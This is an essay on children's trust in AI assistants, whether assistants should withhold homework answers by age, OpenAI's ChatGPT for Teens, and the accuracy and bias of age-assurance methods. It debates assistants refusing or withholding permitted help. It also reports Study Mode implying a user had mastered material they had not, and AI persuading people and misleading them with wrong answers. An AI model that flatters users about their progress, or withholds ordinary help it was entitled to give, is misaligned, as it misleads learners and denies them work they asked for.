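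Choosing a source is also different from believing it. In *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026) asked 123 fourth- and fifth-graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets," a made-up word. The children chose books, search engines or other nonhuman sources in 74 percent of their responses, yet they rated people as more trustworthy.

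### Robots that give wrong answers

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In Asch's task, participants say aloud which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The right answer is obvious, but on 12 of the 18 trials, their companions answer first and all give the same wrong answer. Sixty adults did the task either alone, with three people who were in on the trick, or with three small humanoid robots. The human companions made the adults less accurate, but the robots did not.

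The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, either alone or with the robots. On the trick trials, the children with robots were less accurate than the children on their own, and 74 percent of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Random errors would have matched about half the time, because each trial had only two wrong lines. Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with human companions, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether children yield more to robots than to classmates. Some children may also have gone along with the robots without believing them.

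*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result. In the study, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played an online word game with either a robot or a woman on video. On each of eight turns, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, then the player picked a name and found out whether it was right. The partner was right on the first four turns and wrong on the last four.

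After the partner's first mistake, 57 to 68 percent of the children followed its next suggestion, depending on how the partner reacted and whether the partner was a robot. Among adults, 75 to 96 percent did. Over the whole game, 6- and 7-year-olds lost more trust than adults did, by 0.31 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child of that age would lose more trust than a randomly chosen adult about 59 percent of the time. The 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ reliably from either group.

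The two experiments probably got different results because they tested different things. The children in Vollmer's experiment had to contradict three robots aloud and never heard which answer was correct, while those in Flanagan's learned after every turn whether their partner had been wrong. Homework isn't much like either experiment. A student copying an assistant's answers at home faces no group pressure, but may not learn for a week that an answer was wrong, and so has little chance to become skeptical.

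### Answers from chatbots

Researchers have only recently begun to study how children judge language models. Jaggy, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Almighty ChatGPT?*, surveyed 870 gifted students in grades 6 to 8. In 2023, 20 percent of them thought generative AI knows everything, compared with 16 percent in 2024. Students who answered in both years did not change their view on average, even though they were a year older.

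Two student projects at the University of Michigan studied children aged 7 to 14. Bakhtiari and Girouard, in *Age Related Differences in Children’s Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, showed children pairs of statements from chatbots, adults or doctors and asked who had made an error. With about half of the planned data collected, younger children were finding the error less often than older ones. But the errors were apparently grammatical, so the task partly measures reading skill. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children’s Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children whom they would rather consult about their health. They chose a doctor over a chatbot 98 percent of the time, but an ordinary grown-up over a chatbot only 60 percent.

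A child who says in a survey that they trust a chatbot may mean only that it works. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 students aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots and choose how confident the chatbots should sound. When a student's instructions were vague, the software inserted fluent but wrong answers. Students aged 10 to 13 chose more confident chatbots than those aged 14 to 18, although these groups had only 24 and 15 members. Some students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do.

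Wrong AI answers also mislead adults. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people answered correctly 27 percent of the time without AI and 9 percent with it. The share willing to admit that they did not know fell from 44 to 3 percent. In another study, people accepted incorrect AI answers 80 percent of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This shows that AI can persuade adults, but the study did not compare them with children, so it does not show whether children are easier to persuade.

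None of these researchers gave the same wrong chatbot answers to both children and adults, so the size of the age difference is unknown. The word game comes closest to that comparison, and in it the adults were modestly more trusting than the children.

### Belief, friendship and failure to check

People who say that children trust AI too much may mean that children believe its answers, treat it as a friend, or do not check what it tells them. These habits change with age in different ways.

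Older children sometimes trust a machine's answers more than younger children do. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which older children were less inclined than younger ones to see machines as human but more inclined to trust the information machines gave them. Researchers at a meeting of the Society for Research in Child Development reported that, in a group aged 4 to 8, the older children trusted unfamiliar search engines as much as familiar ones, while the younger children were more cautious.

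As children get older, they become less likely to see a machine as a person. In Flanagan's study, younger children were more likely than older ones to say that the robot had feelings and could think for itself. But even young children may not fully believe this. In *Empathy or Utility*, Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) found that 80 children aged 4 to 8 denied that AI had feelings and thought people should treat it well mostly so that it would keep working. People also still use chatbots as companions once they know what they are talking to. *72% of Teen AI Chatbot Users Risk Mistaking Algorithms for Friends* (2026) cites a survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers had used chatbots as companions.

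Seeing an assistant as a friend is also less closely linked to believing what it says than it seems. Children in Flanagan's study trusted the robot more if they thought it knew a lot of answers, but not if they thought it had a mind. Adults who considered the robot humanlike trusted it less. Reminding a 9-year-old that the assistant is only a machine may therefore do little to make the child doubt its answers to algebra problems.

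People get better at finding errors as they get older, but people of all ages often fail to use this ability. A 15-year-old may know how to check an answer and still not bother at midnight, when self-control is weaker. But young children will check if they have a reason to. Scientific American's *Four-Year-Olds Respond to Misinformation by Exercising Instinctive Skepticism Muscles* describes experiments in which children aged 4 to 7 looked for evidence before accepting a strange claim.

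### The empathy gap

*‘No, Alexa, no!’*, a 2024 paper by the education researcher Nomisha Kurian, describes an "empathy gap" in language models, which can sound warm and attentive without understanding what a child feels or needs. Children may confide in a model because it sounds caring, and it may then respond badly to something that an attentive adult would notice. The title refers to a 2021 incident in which Amazon's voice assistant suggested that a 10-year-old touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug.

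Suppose the 9-year-old types "I'm stupid, just give me the answers." A cheerful reply with ten correct answers and a cheerful refusal would both miss what matters most in that message. Gökçe Şahin, who cites Kurian's work, wants assistants to adapt to a child's age and abilities and to explain why they cannot answer a request. These aims are sensible, but the empathy gap is also a reason to limit what an assistant may decide, because if it often misreads children, it will also be a poor judge of when to override them.

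### Whether misplaced trust justifies an override

If a child wrongly believes that an assistant is always right, the assistant can usually correct the mistake in a sentence, as it would for the evening student. A soft paternalist might conclude that the assistant should withhold its answers instead, but it is hard to see why it should skip the correction if the child can understand it.

The argument also does not separate the risk that a copied homework answer is wrong from the risk that the student learns nothing even if every answer is right. Trusting the assistant's accuracy too much increases only the first risk. A company that withholds correct answers to make students practice needs evidence about learning, which studies of trust do not provide.

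Showing uncertainty is a milder response to the first risk. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed doubt. People need this help because wrong answers look much like right ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated how well each answer helped them judge its accuracy, and correct answers scored barely higher than incorrect ones, at 3.45 against 3.38. But the assistant has to express doubt selectively. Adding "I may be wrong" to every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check, and it could put off 6- and 7-year-olds, who lose trust quickly.

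Schools can also teach students to check a chatbot's answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French students aged 13 to 15 who solved six science problems with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models fail and how to question them. For half of the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important details and tended to produce a poor answer. When students used such a prompt, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher. The increase in follow-up questions is large for two hours of teaching, but the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and nobody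 knows whether the effect lasts beyond two days.

People who check sources can still accept a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants checked sources 30 times and still agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in four of those cases.

Algebra answers are unusually easy to check. If the assistant gives 7 as the missing number in "8 + ? = 15," the 9-year-old can add 8 and 7. If it gives the 15-year-old x = 5 for 3x + 5 = 20, the student can multiply 5 by 3 and add 5. An assistant could supply all ten answers and show how to test the first one. This would reduce misplaced trust and teach a little algebra, and the evening student would benefit as much as the children.

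Age matters more when a mistake could hurt someone before they discover it. If the 35-year-old asks how many painkillers to take, they can check the assistant's answer against the label. A 9-year-old may not understand the label, so the assistant should tell them to ask an adult. The child's inability to check the answer, together with the danger, justifies the difference. Neither justifies withholding algebra answers, since the child would lose only a mark for a wrong one.

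An assistant that refuses a child's request because children trust what it says can take advantage of that same trust. A child who believes whatever the assistant says will also believe that the answer would be bad for them, and is less likely than an adult to object if the assistant is wrong.

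## Setting how much schoolwork help each age gets by default

A company that withholds correct answers to make students practice is hoping they will learn more that way. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of this approach in ChatGPT for users under 18.

### How ChatGPT for Teens handles homework

On August 18, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of ordinary ChatGPT rather than a separate app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if the company's age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18. The 35-year-old evening student would normally get the standard version. OpenAI did not design the teen version for 9-year-olds, but a 9-year-old who used ChatGPT anyway would presumably be placed in it if the system correctly estimated that they were under 18.

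Three of its features affect homework. Study Mode guides a learner with questions and steps instead of giving the answer at once, and checks the learner's understanding. Homework reminders appear when a teen seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, and redirect them to Study Mode. Study Hours lets a teen or parent choose times when new conversations start in Study Mode. A 15-year-old who types "just give me the answers to these ten algebra problems" would most likely see a homework reminder.

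These features are milder in practice than the launch suggested. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, the reminders "may suggest" Study Mode. Parents who link their account to a teen's can make new conversations start in Study Mode, either all day or only during Study Hours, but OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists both settings as off by default. Even when turned on, they do not apply to conversations in Projects, which group related chats, or with custom versions of ChatGPT, and conversations already open may keep their old settings. In The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026), the columnist Brian X. Chen found that the teen version still does a user's homework.

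A 15-year-old with no linked parent gets a caution and an invitation to study, which are among the mildest overrides. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* described the product as focused on learning "rather than serving up answers," which fits its aim better than its default settings.

### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI had already published principles for users aged 13 to 17, as part of the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

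1. Put teens' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals.
2. Promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources.
3. Treat teens like teens, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.
4. Be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The December announcement called for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual content, dangerous activities and disordered eating, but did not mention homework. In August, OpenAI said that ChatGPT for Teens would extend those commitments with a focus on learning. A teen who asks for a quick answer can now get steps and questions that help them work it out. But the specific changes OpenAI described in the updated principles were about other things, such as romantic language and emotional dependence.

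The first commitment can't settle the algebra case, because giving a student ten homework answers doesn't endanger anyone. The third is more relevant, and resembles Franklin-Hall's view of the teenage years as a distinct stage of life. But its wording is the same for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and a company could cite it to justify either insisting on a lesson or letting the student skip one. Arthur Evans, the head of the American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft, urged developers to be more protective of younger users, but the homework features don't distinguish between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

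Transparency has a clearer implication. A reminder should tell the 15-year-old why it has appeared and how to get the answers anyway.

### Early usage figures

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI released its first figures on teen use. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that teens average less than 15 minutes a day and that under 2 percent use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight. Users with access to the teen version sent more education-related messages and used tools such as Study Mode. Sina Finance (2026) put the difference at 2.7 million messages but did not give the period or the number of students in each group, so a rate per student cannot be calculated.

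More messages about schoolwork do not necessarily mean more learning. "Just give me the answers" counts as an education-related message, and a student in Study Mode may send ten messages about a problem that would otherwise have taken one. OpenAI also reported that after nearly half of break reminders, the teen took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those conversations would have ended anyway, so this does not show how much the reminders changed. A useful report on homework reminders would take similar students who did and did not receive them and compare their marks on a later test taken without ChatGPT.

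### What teachers and students made of it

For *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens*, Weldon (2026) interviewed Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal in Oklahoma, and Annie, an 11th-grader in Alabama. Yeager asked for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men* and got questions about the characters instead. She liked this, and thought the product could help students who have nobody at home to ask. Annie couldn't ask her family for help with Spanish because none of them speak it. She found that ChatGPT used basic verbs to work out her level before moving on, but drifted from the teaching style she had requested in long conversations.

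Yeager still would not use it in a classroom. She told Weldon that students need to hear a skilled teacher think aloud, and that teens who want shortcuts will find them in other AI programs. The second point is a serious problem for any strict default, because a student who switches to another app also loses whatever explanation ChatGPT would have given.

Other teachers disagreed about the product, partly along subject lines. In Northeastern University's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens*, the chemistry teacher Mark Casto welcomed it because he already teaches students to use AI for quizzes and studying. Sarah Rothschild, who teaches high school and college students in Maryland, was deeply skeptical, especially about its use in the humanities. She has watched students use AI to write class discussion posts and to reply to classmates, and she now sets more work in class and asks for several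 drafts.

In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a college writing teacher found a similar divide between subjects. The test predates the teen version. Asked to write 0.000084 in scientific notation, the teacher deliberately gave the wrong answer, 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Study Mode caught the mistake and explained how to reach the right answer, 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. It did much worse with an essay. It refused to write the paper, but then supplied a list of arguments, a thesis statement with three blanks, and finally a polished version of the teacher's opening paragraph. Its replies also implied more than once that the teacher had mastered material they had not.

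The case for making guided help the default depends on students still doing the work themselves. Study Mode can probably leave the work to them in algebra, but a student sent there for help with an essay may end up with a ready-made paragraph and the impression of having done the work.

### Help that comes through a school

Students also get AI help through their schools. Axios reports that Google turned on its Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom for K-12 schools the week before OpenAI's launch. OpenAI intends ChatGPT for Teens for use outside the classroom and offers teachers and school districts a separate product that institutions manage.

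The setting affects who may choose a strict default. A school can restrict its assistant to hints for a graded unit because the teacher knows what the worksheet is for and can lift the restriction for a student who has already learned the topic. A company that sells directly to teenagers doesn't know the purpose of the work or what the student has learned, so it should be slower than a school to withhold answers, even from the same 15-year-old.

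### What would show that age matters

Suppose researchers randomly assign students to practice algebra with plain answers from an AI, with guided help from an AI, or with no AI, and then give them all an exam without AI. The exam scores are the important result, because practice scores would be misleading when some students can copy the answers. If the students who had plain answers did worst on the exam, that would be good evidence that ready-made answers damage learning.

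If all the students were 15, however, the trial would not show that a company should treat 15-year-olds differently from adults. Suppose it had also included adult beginners, and copying had lowered both groups' exam scores by 8 points. That loss would be a reason to withhold answers from the evening student too. A company that withholds them only from the teenager must have some further reason. Harm is necessary to justify overriding anybody, but it cannot explain why the company treats the two students differently.

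It is also easy to find a difference in harm where none exists. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each result has a standard error of 3 points, so chance alone would typically move it by about that much.

| Group | Exam points lost with plain answers | Loss divided by standard error | Conventionally significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Adult beginners | 5 | 1.7 | No |
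| Difference between the groups | 3 | 0.7 | No |

The last row gives the proper comparison between teenagers and adults. The gap is 3 points and its standard error is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The results therefore don't show that plain answers harm teenagers but not adults.

Comparing separate trials is even riskier. If one tests teenagers on compulsory mathematics and another tests adult volunteers on a new programming tool, the groups differ in subject, motivation and prior knowledge as well as age. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials, can report average effects by school level, but it has the same problem unless it can separate the effect of age from the effects of these other differences. The best evidence would come from trials in which beginners of different ages learn the same material with the same assistant.

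OpenAI's argument for Study Mode gives no reason to expect a large age difference. OpenAI cites research showing that people understand and remember more when they retrieve information and explain it to themselves than when they passively review it. Adults learn by practicing too, and Edutopia describes Study Mode as designed for college students. OpenAI says its early evaluations found promising gains in student performance, but the launch announcement gives no figures or comparison by age. Annika Marie Schoene, a researcher in AI health safety, told Northeastern University that outsiders cannot verify much of what AI companies claim about critical thinking. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky support a distinct experience for minors and ask for evidence that OpenAI's version works.

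It is sensible to assume for now that copying harms an adult beginner's learning about as much as that of a teenager at the same level. A company that wants different defaults for the two age groups therefore needs another reason for them.

### Other reasons for an age difference

The law requires the 15-year-old to be in school, so learning algebra is not entirely up to them, whereas the evening student enrolled voluntarily and can drop the class at any time. Teachers also use homework to see who is stuck, which is harder when students copy the answers. These are good reasons for schools to insist on practice. They are weaker reasons for a company to do so, because no legislature has asked it to enforce homework, and compulsory schooling may end before 18. Under the Wisconsin law at issue in *Yoder*, it ended at 16, so the argument from compulsory schooling would not apply under such a law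 to a 17-year-old who stayed in school by choice.

Self-control gives a company a stronger reason to vary the default by age, because it matures later than the abilities needed for calm decisions. If a midnight deadline strains self-control, a teenager may abandon a good study plan more often than an adult would, though it is still a guess that such deadlines have this effect. Study Hours suit this problem well when the teen sets them in advance. Many adults also lose their resolve at midnight, so they should be able to set the same schedule.

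A young person's longer future might justify somewhat more concern for a teenager than for an adult student. A 15-year-old has more years ahead in which to use algebra, and the claim to an open future depends partly on that. Someone who starts work at 18 and retires at 65 has 47 working years, while the evening student has 30. But that difference shrinks a little with each year of age and does not suddenly drop at 18. An adult who needs algebra to qualify as an electrician may also need it sooner than the teenager does.

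Another, simpler reason for different defaults is that age helps predict whether a request is homework. Ten algebra problems from a 15-year-old are almost certainly homework. A 35-year-old who sends the same problems could be a student, a parent checking a child's worksheet, or a teacher writing an answer key. Opening with a lesson would therefore waste adults' time more often than teenagers', even if adult learners benefit from lessons just as much. This supports different defaults even if teenagers choose as well as adults do. It no longer applies once an adult mentions an evening class, which gives the assistant good reason to offer guided steps.

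### Three defaults for the algebra users

A company could give answers on request, default to guided help that the user can switch off, or default to guided help that only a parent can switch off. The table shows the likely result for each user.

| User | Answers on request | Guided help with an opt-out | Guided help only a parent can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-year-old | Finishes quickly, probably without seeing what the practice was for | Gets a start on the work, but may opt out without much thought | Practices, provided a parent is around when the child already knows the topic |
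| 15-year-old | Gets the choice an adult gets, including late at night | Sees the alternative first and can decline it in one message | May lose an hour of sleep or switch to another app |
| 35-year-old | Gets what they asked for | Has to send an extra message, which is annoying every evening | Has no parent to ask |

The last entry describes a real problem. Age prediction sometimes places adults in the teen version, and OpenAI lets them verify their age to get out. If the default has an opt-out, the evening student can get around the mistake with one message. Under a parental lock, the student could lose the whole evening, because verification takes time and the worksheet is due at nine. Accurate age prediction therefore matters more when the default for teenagers is stricter.

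A lock also needs a parent who is willing and able to manage it, which the student in Yeager's example, who has no help at home, may not have. A parent who works nights can't lift the lock for a child who has solved twenty similar puzzles and wants to check the last ten, so the rule would be hardest on the families the product is supposed to help most.

The 9-year-old should start with guided help, and a parent should be able to lock that setting for a short unit of work. Even when it is locked, the assistant should give the answers once the child solves a couple of problems unaided. Without a lock, the child can opt out of guided help after trying one problem.

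The 15-year-old should get guided help with an opt-out. The assistant might write, "I can take you through the first one, or just send all ten. Is this practice for a test?" If the student asks for the answers, the assistant should send them and not raise the subject again for that worksheet. Because this default requires so little of the student, weaker self-control and the strong likelihood that this is homework are together enough to justify it, though neither would justify a refusal.

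From about 16, students should get answers on request at any hour, with a brief offer of guided help. OpenAI's single category for ages 13 to 17 is simpler, but it gives a 17-year-old preparing for college the same reminders as a 13-year-old. Students 16 or over, and adults who get the reminders by mistake, should be able to turn them off permanently.

Some parents will want a lock for a 15-year-old anyway. ChatGPT's current arrangement is partly a reasonable compromise. A teen cannot change a linked parent's settings but can unlink the accounts, and the parent is then notified. This lets a teen who objects to step-by-step help opt out, though they will have to talk to their parent about it. But according to OpenAI, unlinking also stops the notifications that warn a parent about a serious risk of self-harm. A 15-year-old should not have to turn off those warnings to get direct answers to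 algebra homework. OpenAI could fix this by letting teens opt out of the homework settings separately.

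## Finding out how old the user is

A company can give a 15-year-old guided steps and a 35-year-old plain answers only if it can tell them apart, and their requests for ten algebra answers look the same. Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. A company can ask users their age, check their identity documents, analyze their faces, rely on an app store's information about them, or infer their age from how they use the product. The more reliable methods tend to require more personal information, so the best choice depends on what the company will do with the result.

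### Self-declaration and identity documents

With self-declaration, the user types a date of birth or ticks a box at sign-up, and the company takes their word for it. This reveals very little about the user, and a 9-year-old can defeat it by picking an earlier year. It becomes less reliable as the consequences of giving a real age become more severe, because users have more reason to lie. A 15-year-old who expects to be offered guided steps they can skip may well give their real age, but one who expects the company to close their account probably won't.

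To verify age from a document, a verification company asks the user to photograph a passport or driver's license and often to take a live selfie. It checks that the document looks valid, compares any selfie with the document's photo, and reads the date of birth. OpenAI uses a company called Persona for this. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the photo of the document must show the user's name, face and date of birth, but the user may cover the ID number. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate without seeing the document.

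Checking a valid document is the only one of these methods that can reliably distinguish someone a week short of 18 from someone a week past it. The selfie makes it harder for a 15-year-old to use a parent's license, but it does not stop a parent from verifying an account and then handing it to the child. Document checks also exclude adults who have no documents.

### Facial age estimation

*Part D* (2025) of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the Australian government funded, describes facial age estimation in four steps. The system takes an image of the user's face, analyzes it with a model trained to predict age, reports whether the user is likely to be over a certain age, and deletes the image. The system does not need to identify the user.

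Because the estimate is uncertain, a service can set a buffer around its age limit. An adults-only service might accept anyone who looks 21 or older, reject anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for other evidence. It also has to check that a live person is in front of the camera, since a teenager could hold up a photograph of someone older.

Some people look older or younger than they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of facial age estimation, tried six algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports that all six overestimated his age in nearly every photograph, often by around five years. A 15-year-old who looks 20 may therefore pass an age check every time, and an adult who looks 16 cannot fix the problem by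 taking another selfie.

### Signals from an app store

Apple's and Google's app stores may already have an age on record for a phone's owner. When someone opens an app, the store can tell the developer the account's age group, and the developer applies its own rule. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that people cannot sign in to the Claude mobile app if the store has identified them as under 18. Anthropic is introducing the check in stages, as laws in certain US states begin to require stores to verify and share ages.

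The developer learns the user's age group from the app store without seeing a face or a document, although the store needs some evidence of age itself. The main weakness is that the age group is the account holder's, so a 9-year-old who borrows a parent's tablet will look like an adult. A check in a mobile app also doesn't cover someone who opens the same assistant in a web browser.

### How OpenAI predicts age

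Age prediction infers a user's age from account details and behavior. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 20, 2026) describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user stated. The current help page also lists the general topics a user discusses. The model's estimate can put an account in the teen version even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. OpenAI also defaults to the protections for under-18s when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

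If its age prediction changes, OpenAI may move an adult who has used the standard version for months to the teen version. It then sends an email and a prompt to verify. The user opens the account settings and gives Persona a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that they are an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting their age. People who do nothing can keep using ChatGPT with the protections on. In January, OpenAI promised that misplaced users would always have a fast, simple way to correct the mistake. It now warns on its help page that verification is not available to every account, but still promises it to adults moved by an updated prediction.

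Most users don't have to do anything for age prediction to work, but the company has to study their habits. It may also fail to tell students of different ages apart. A 35-year-old who takes an evening class, asks about school algebra and is most active after work could have much the same pattern of use as a teenager. A company might also count the same evidence twice, inferring that users are teenagers because they ask about algebra and then treating their algebra as compulsory homework because they are teenagers.

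OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect," but neither its announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. Outside testers have found accounts that did not switch when they should have.

### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be at least 18 and asks them to confirm this when they sign up. According to Gizmodo, it announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being younger and deactivate their accounts. A revised privacy policy covering age checks took effect on July 8, 2026. SQ Magazine reports that flagged users can regain access through the verification company Yoti, with a selfie, a document scan or an over-18 credential from Yoti's app. An Anthropic spokesperson referred TechCrunch (2026) to a colleague's post saying that the change affects only a "small subset of users," but would not say how many.

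Some minors can still use Claude despite the rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has separate guidelines for products serving minors, so a 15-year-old may get algebra help from Claude through another company's learning app.

Anthropic doesn't have to design a teen version of its app under its approach, but the approach makes a mistake more serious. If OpenAI wrongly decides that the evening student is a minor, the student gets homework reminders and some limits on sensitive content, whereas if Anthropic makes the same mistake, the student loses access to the assistant until they prove their age. A 15-year-old whom Anthropic correctly identifies also loses access, including to any useful help with algebra.

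### Accuracy near 13, 16 and 18

The Australian trial tested facial estimation mostly on school students, so it is especially useful for judging performance near the ages that matter here. The table shows the systems' average share of wrong decisions about whether someone was at least 13 or at least 16.

| True age | Is the user at least 13? | Is the user at least 16? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% wrongly accepted | 25% wrongly accepted (all ages under 13) |
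| 13 | 24% wrongly rejected | 38% wrongly accepted |
| 14 | 10% wrongly rejected | 59% wrongly accepted |
| 15 | 6% wrongly rejected | 73% wrongly accepted |
| 16 | 1% wrongly rejected | 14% wrongly rejected |
| 17 | 1% wrongly rejected | 9% wrongly rejected |

The results for 16 overstate how well the systems performed, because they exclude two providers that did consistently badly at that age. They are also somewhat uncertain, since the share of 16-year-olds rejected is 8.5 percent in the trial's text but 13.9 percent in its table. Either way, a company that wanted to start giving plain answers at 16 could not use a selfie to tell 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. The trial's recommended buffer of two or three years would require many 16-year-olds to prove their age in some other way, and they are less likely than adults to have official ID.

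For age limits of 18, NIST reports a test called Challenge-25, which accepts people who look at least 25 and sends everyone else for a further check. On photographs taken in immigration offices, the six algorithms that Hanaoka and colleagues tested in 2024 wrongly accepted between 5 and 35 percent of 17-year-olds and sent between 62 and 94 percent of 18-year-olds for a further check. A 35-year-old will usually pass, so the test mainly inconveniences the youngest adults.

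Raising the age at which the system accepts people keeps out more minors but also turns away more adults. With one algorithm, raising it from 22 to 31 reduced the weighted share of minors accepted from 13.1 to 0.1 percent but increased the share of adults turned away from 4.9 to 22.1 percent.

The technology has improved since then. In an August 2025 update, Hanaoka and colleagues report that a newer algorithm was off by an average of 2.5 years for people aged 18 to 24 on the immigration-office photographs, compared with 3.0 for the best one in 2024. By May 2026, the best algorithm on Challenge-25 wrongly accepted 1.7 percent of minors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Younger ages are harder to tell apart. In October 2024, Biometric Update reported that Yoti's algorithm had a true positive rate of 57 percent for ages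 13 to 16 and a false positive rate of 8.3 percent for ages 8 to 12.

### Unequal errors

Accuracy also varies with the user's sex and birthplace. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reports average errors from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Differences between groups can be much larger near an age limit. In the 2024 tests, one algorithm classified 6 percent of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe as at least 25, but 84 percent of those born in West Africa. Most of the algorithms also accepted underage girls as old enough more often than underage boys, so girls would be more likely to miss protections meant for them.

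The Australian trial found average errors of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest. This difference was acceptable under the trial's rule, which was borrowed from US employment law and tolerates differences of up to 20 percent. *The Guardian* disputed the trial's conclusion. Its analysis of the data, described in Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or southeast Asian background. By the trial's own account, it tested too few people in some groups, and Indigenous people were underrepresented in the systems' training data.

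The trial's fairness test is also the wrong one for this purpose. As Hanaoka and colleagues point out, average error does not show how many people's ages a system badly overestimates. A company needs to know what share of 15-year-olds in each group its system mistakes for adults, and that share can differ greatly between two groups with similar average errors.

### Why many flagged users are adults

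If minors are a small share of an assistant's users, even a good age classifier will be wrong about many of the people it flags as minors. In an invented example, an assistant has 10,000 users, 800 of them minors, and the classifier catches 90 percent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It flags 720 minors and 460 adults, so about 39 percent of the people it flags are adults.

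The company can adjust how much evidence it needs before flagging someone as a minor. In the table, it flags 70 percent of minors and 1 percent of adults under the strictest standard, and 98 percent of minors and 20 percent of adults under the loosest.

| When the company flags a user | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
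| Only when fairly sure | 560 | 240 | 92 | 14% |
| When a minor seems likely | 720 | 80 | 460 | 39% |
| Whenever it is unsure | 784 | 16 | 1,840 | 70% |

Moving from the middle row to the last catches 64 more minors and flags 1,380 more adults, or about 22 adults for each extra minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged users. If they are offered guided steps, each of those adults has to send one extra message, and each minor the system misses loses only the offer. If the company closes their accounts, 1,840 adults have to show their face or a document to software run by a company they don't know, and some will be unable or unwilling to. The 784 minors the system catches lose access to the assistant. The 16 it misses keep using a product meant for adults and now have a reason to hide their age.

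How sure the company should be before flagging a user as a minor depends on the benefit of flagging a minor, *b*, and the harm of flagging an adult, *c*. If the probability that the user is a minor is *p*, flagging them does more good than harm when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means that *p* must exceed *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a homework reminder helps a minor ten times as much as it annoys an adult, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. A randomly chosen user already has an 8 percent chance of being a minor, so slight evidence would be enough. If closing an account harms an adult four times as much as it benefits a minor, the company should be at least 80 percent sure.

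When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the teen version. This policy is thus easy to defend for homework reminders, but harder to defend for the limits on sensitive content that come with them, which may get in the way of an adult writing a violent novel. A company could instead show reminders to anyone who might be a minor and apply stronger restrictions only when it has better evidence that the user is one.

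### Privacy, anonymity and missing documents

Many adults have good reasons not to identify themselves to an assistant, for example when they ask about an illness or a violent partner. Age prediction lets them avoid showing a document, but the system then estimates their age from what they talk about and when. Eligible OpenAI users can stop this only by verifying their age through Persona with a selfie or an ID. Biometric Update criticized OpenAI for describing the selfie check as simple identity verification without plainly calling it biometric.

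Companies can reduce these risks by deleting images promptly or by analyzing faces on the user's own device, as some systems in the Australian trial did. But users still have to trust that the software works as the company describes, and some records remain. TechCrunch reports that Anthropic's policy covers a digital template of the user's face, which some states protect as biometric data, and a lasting record of the result.

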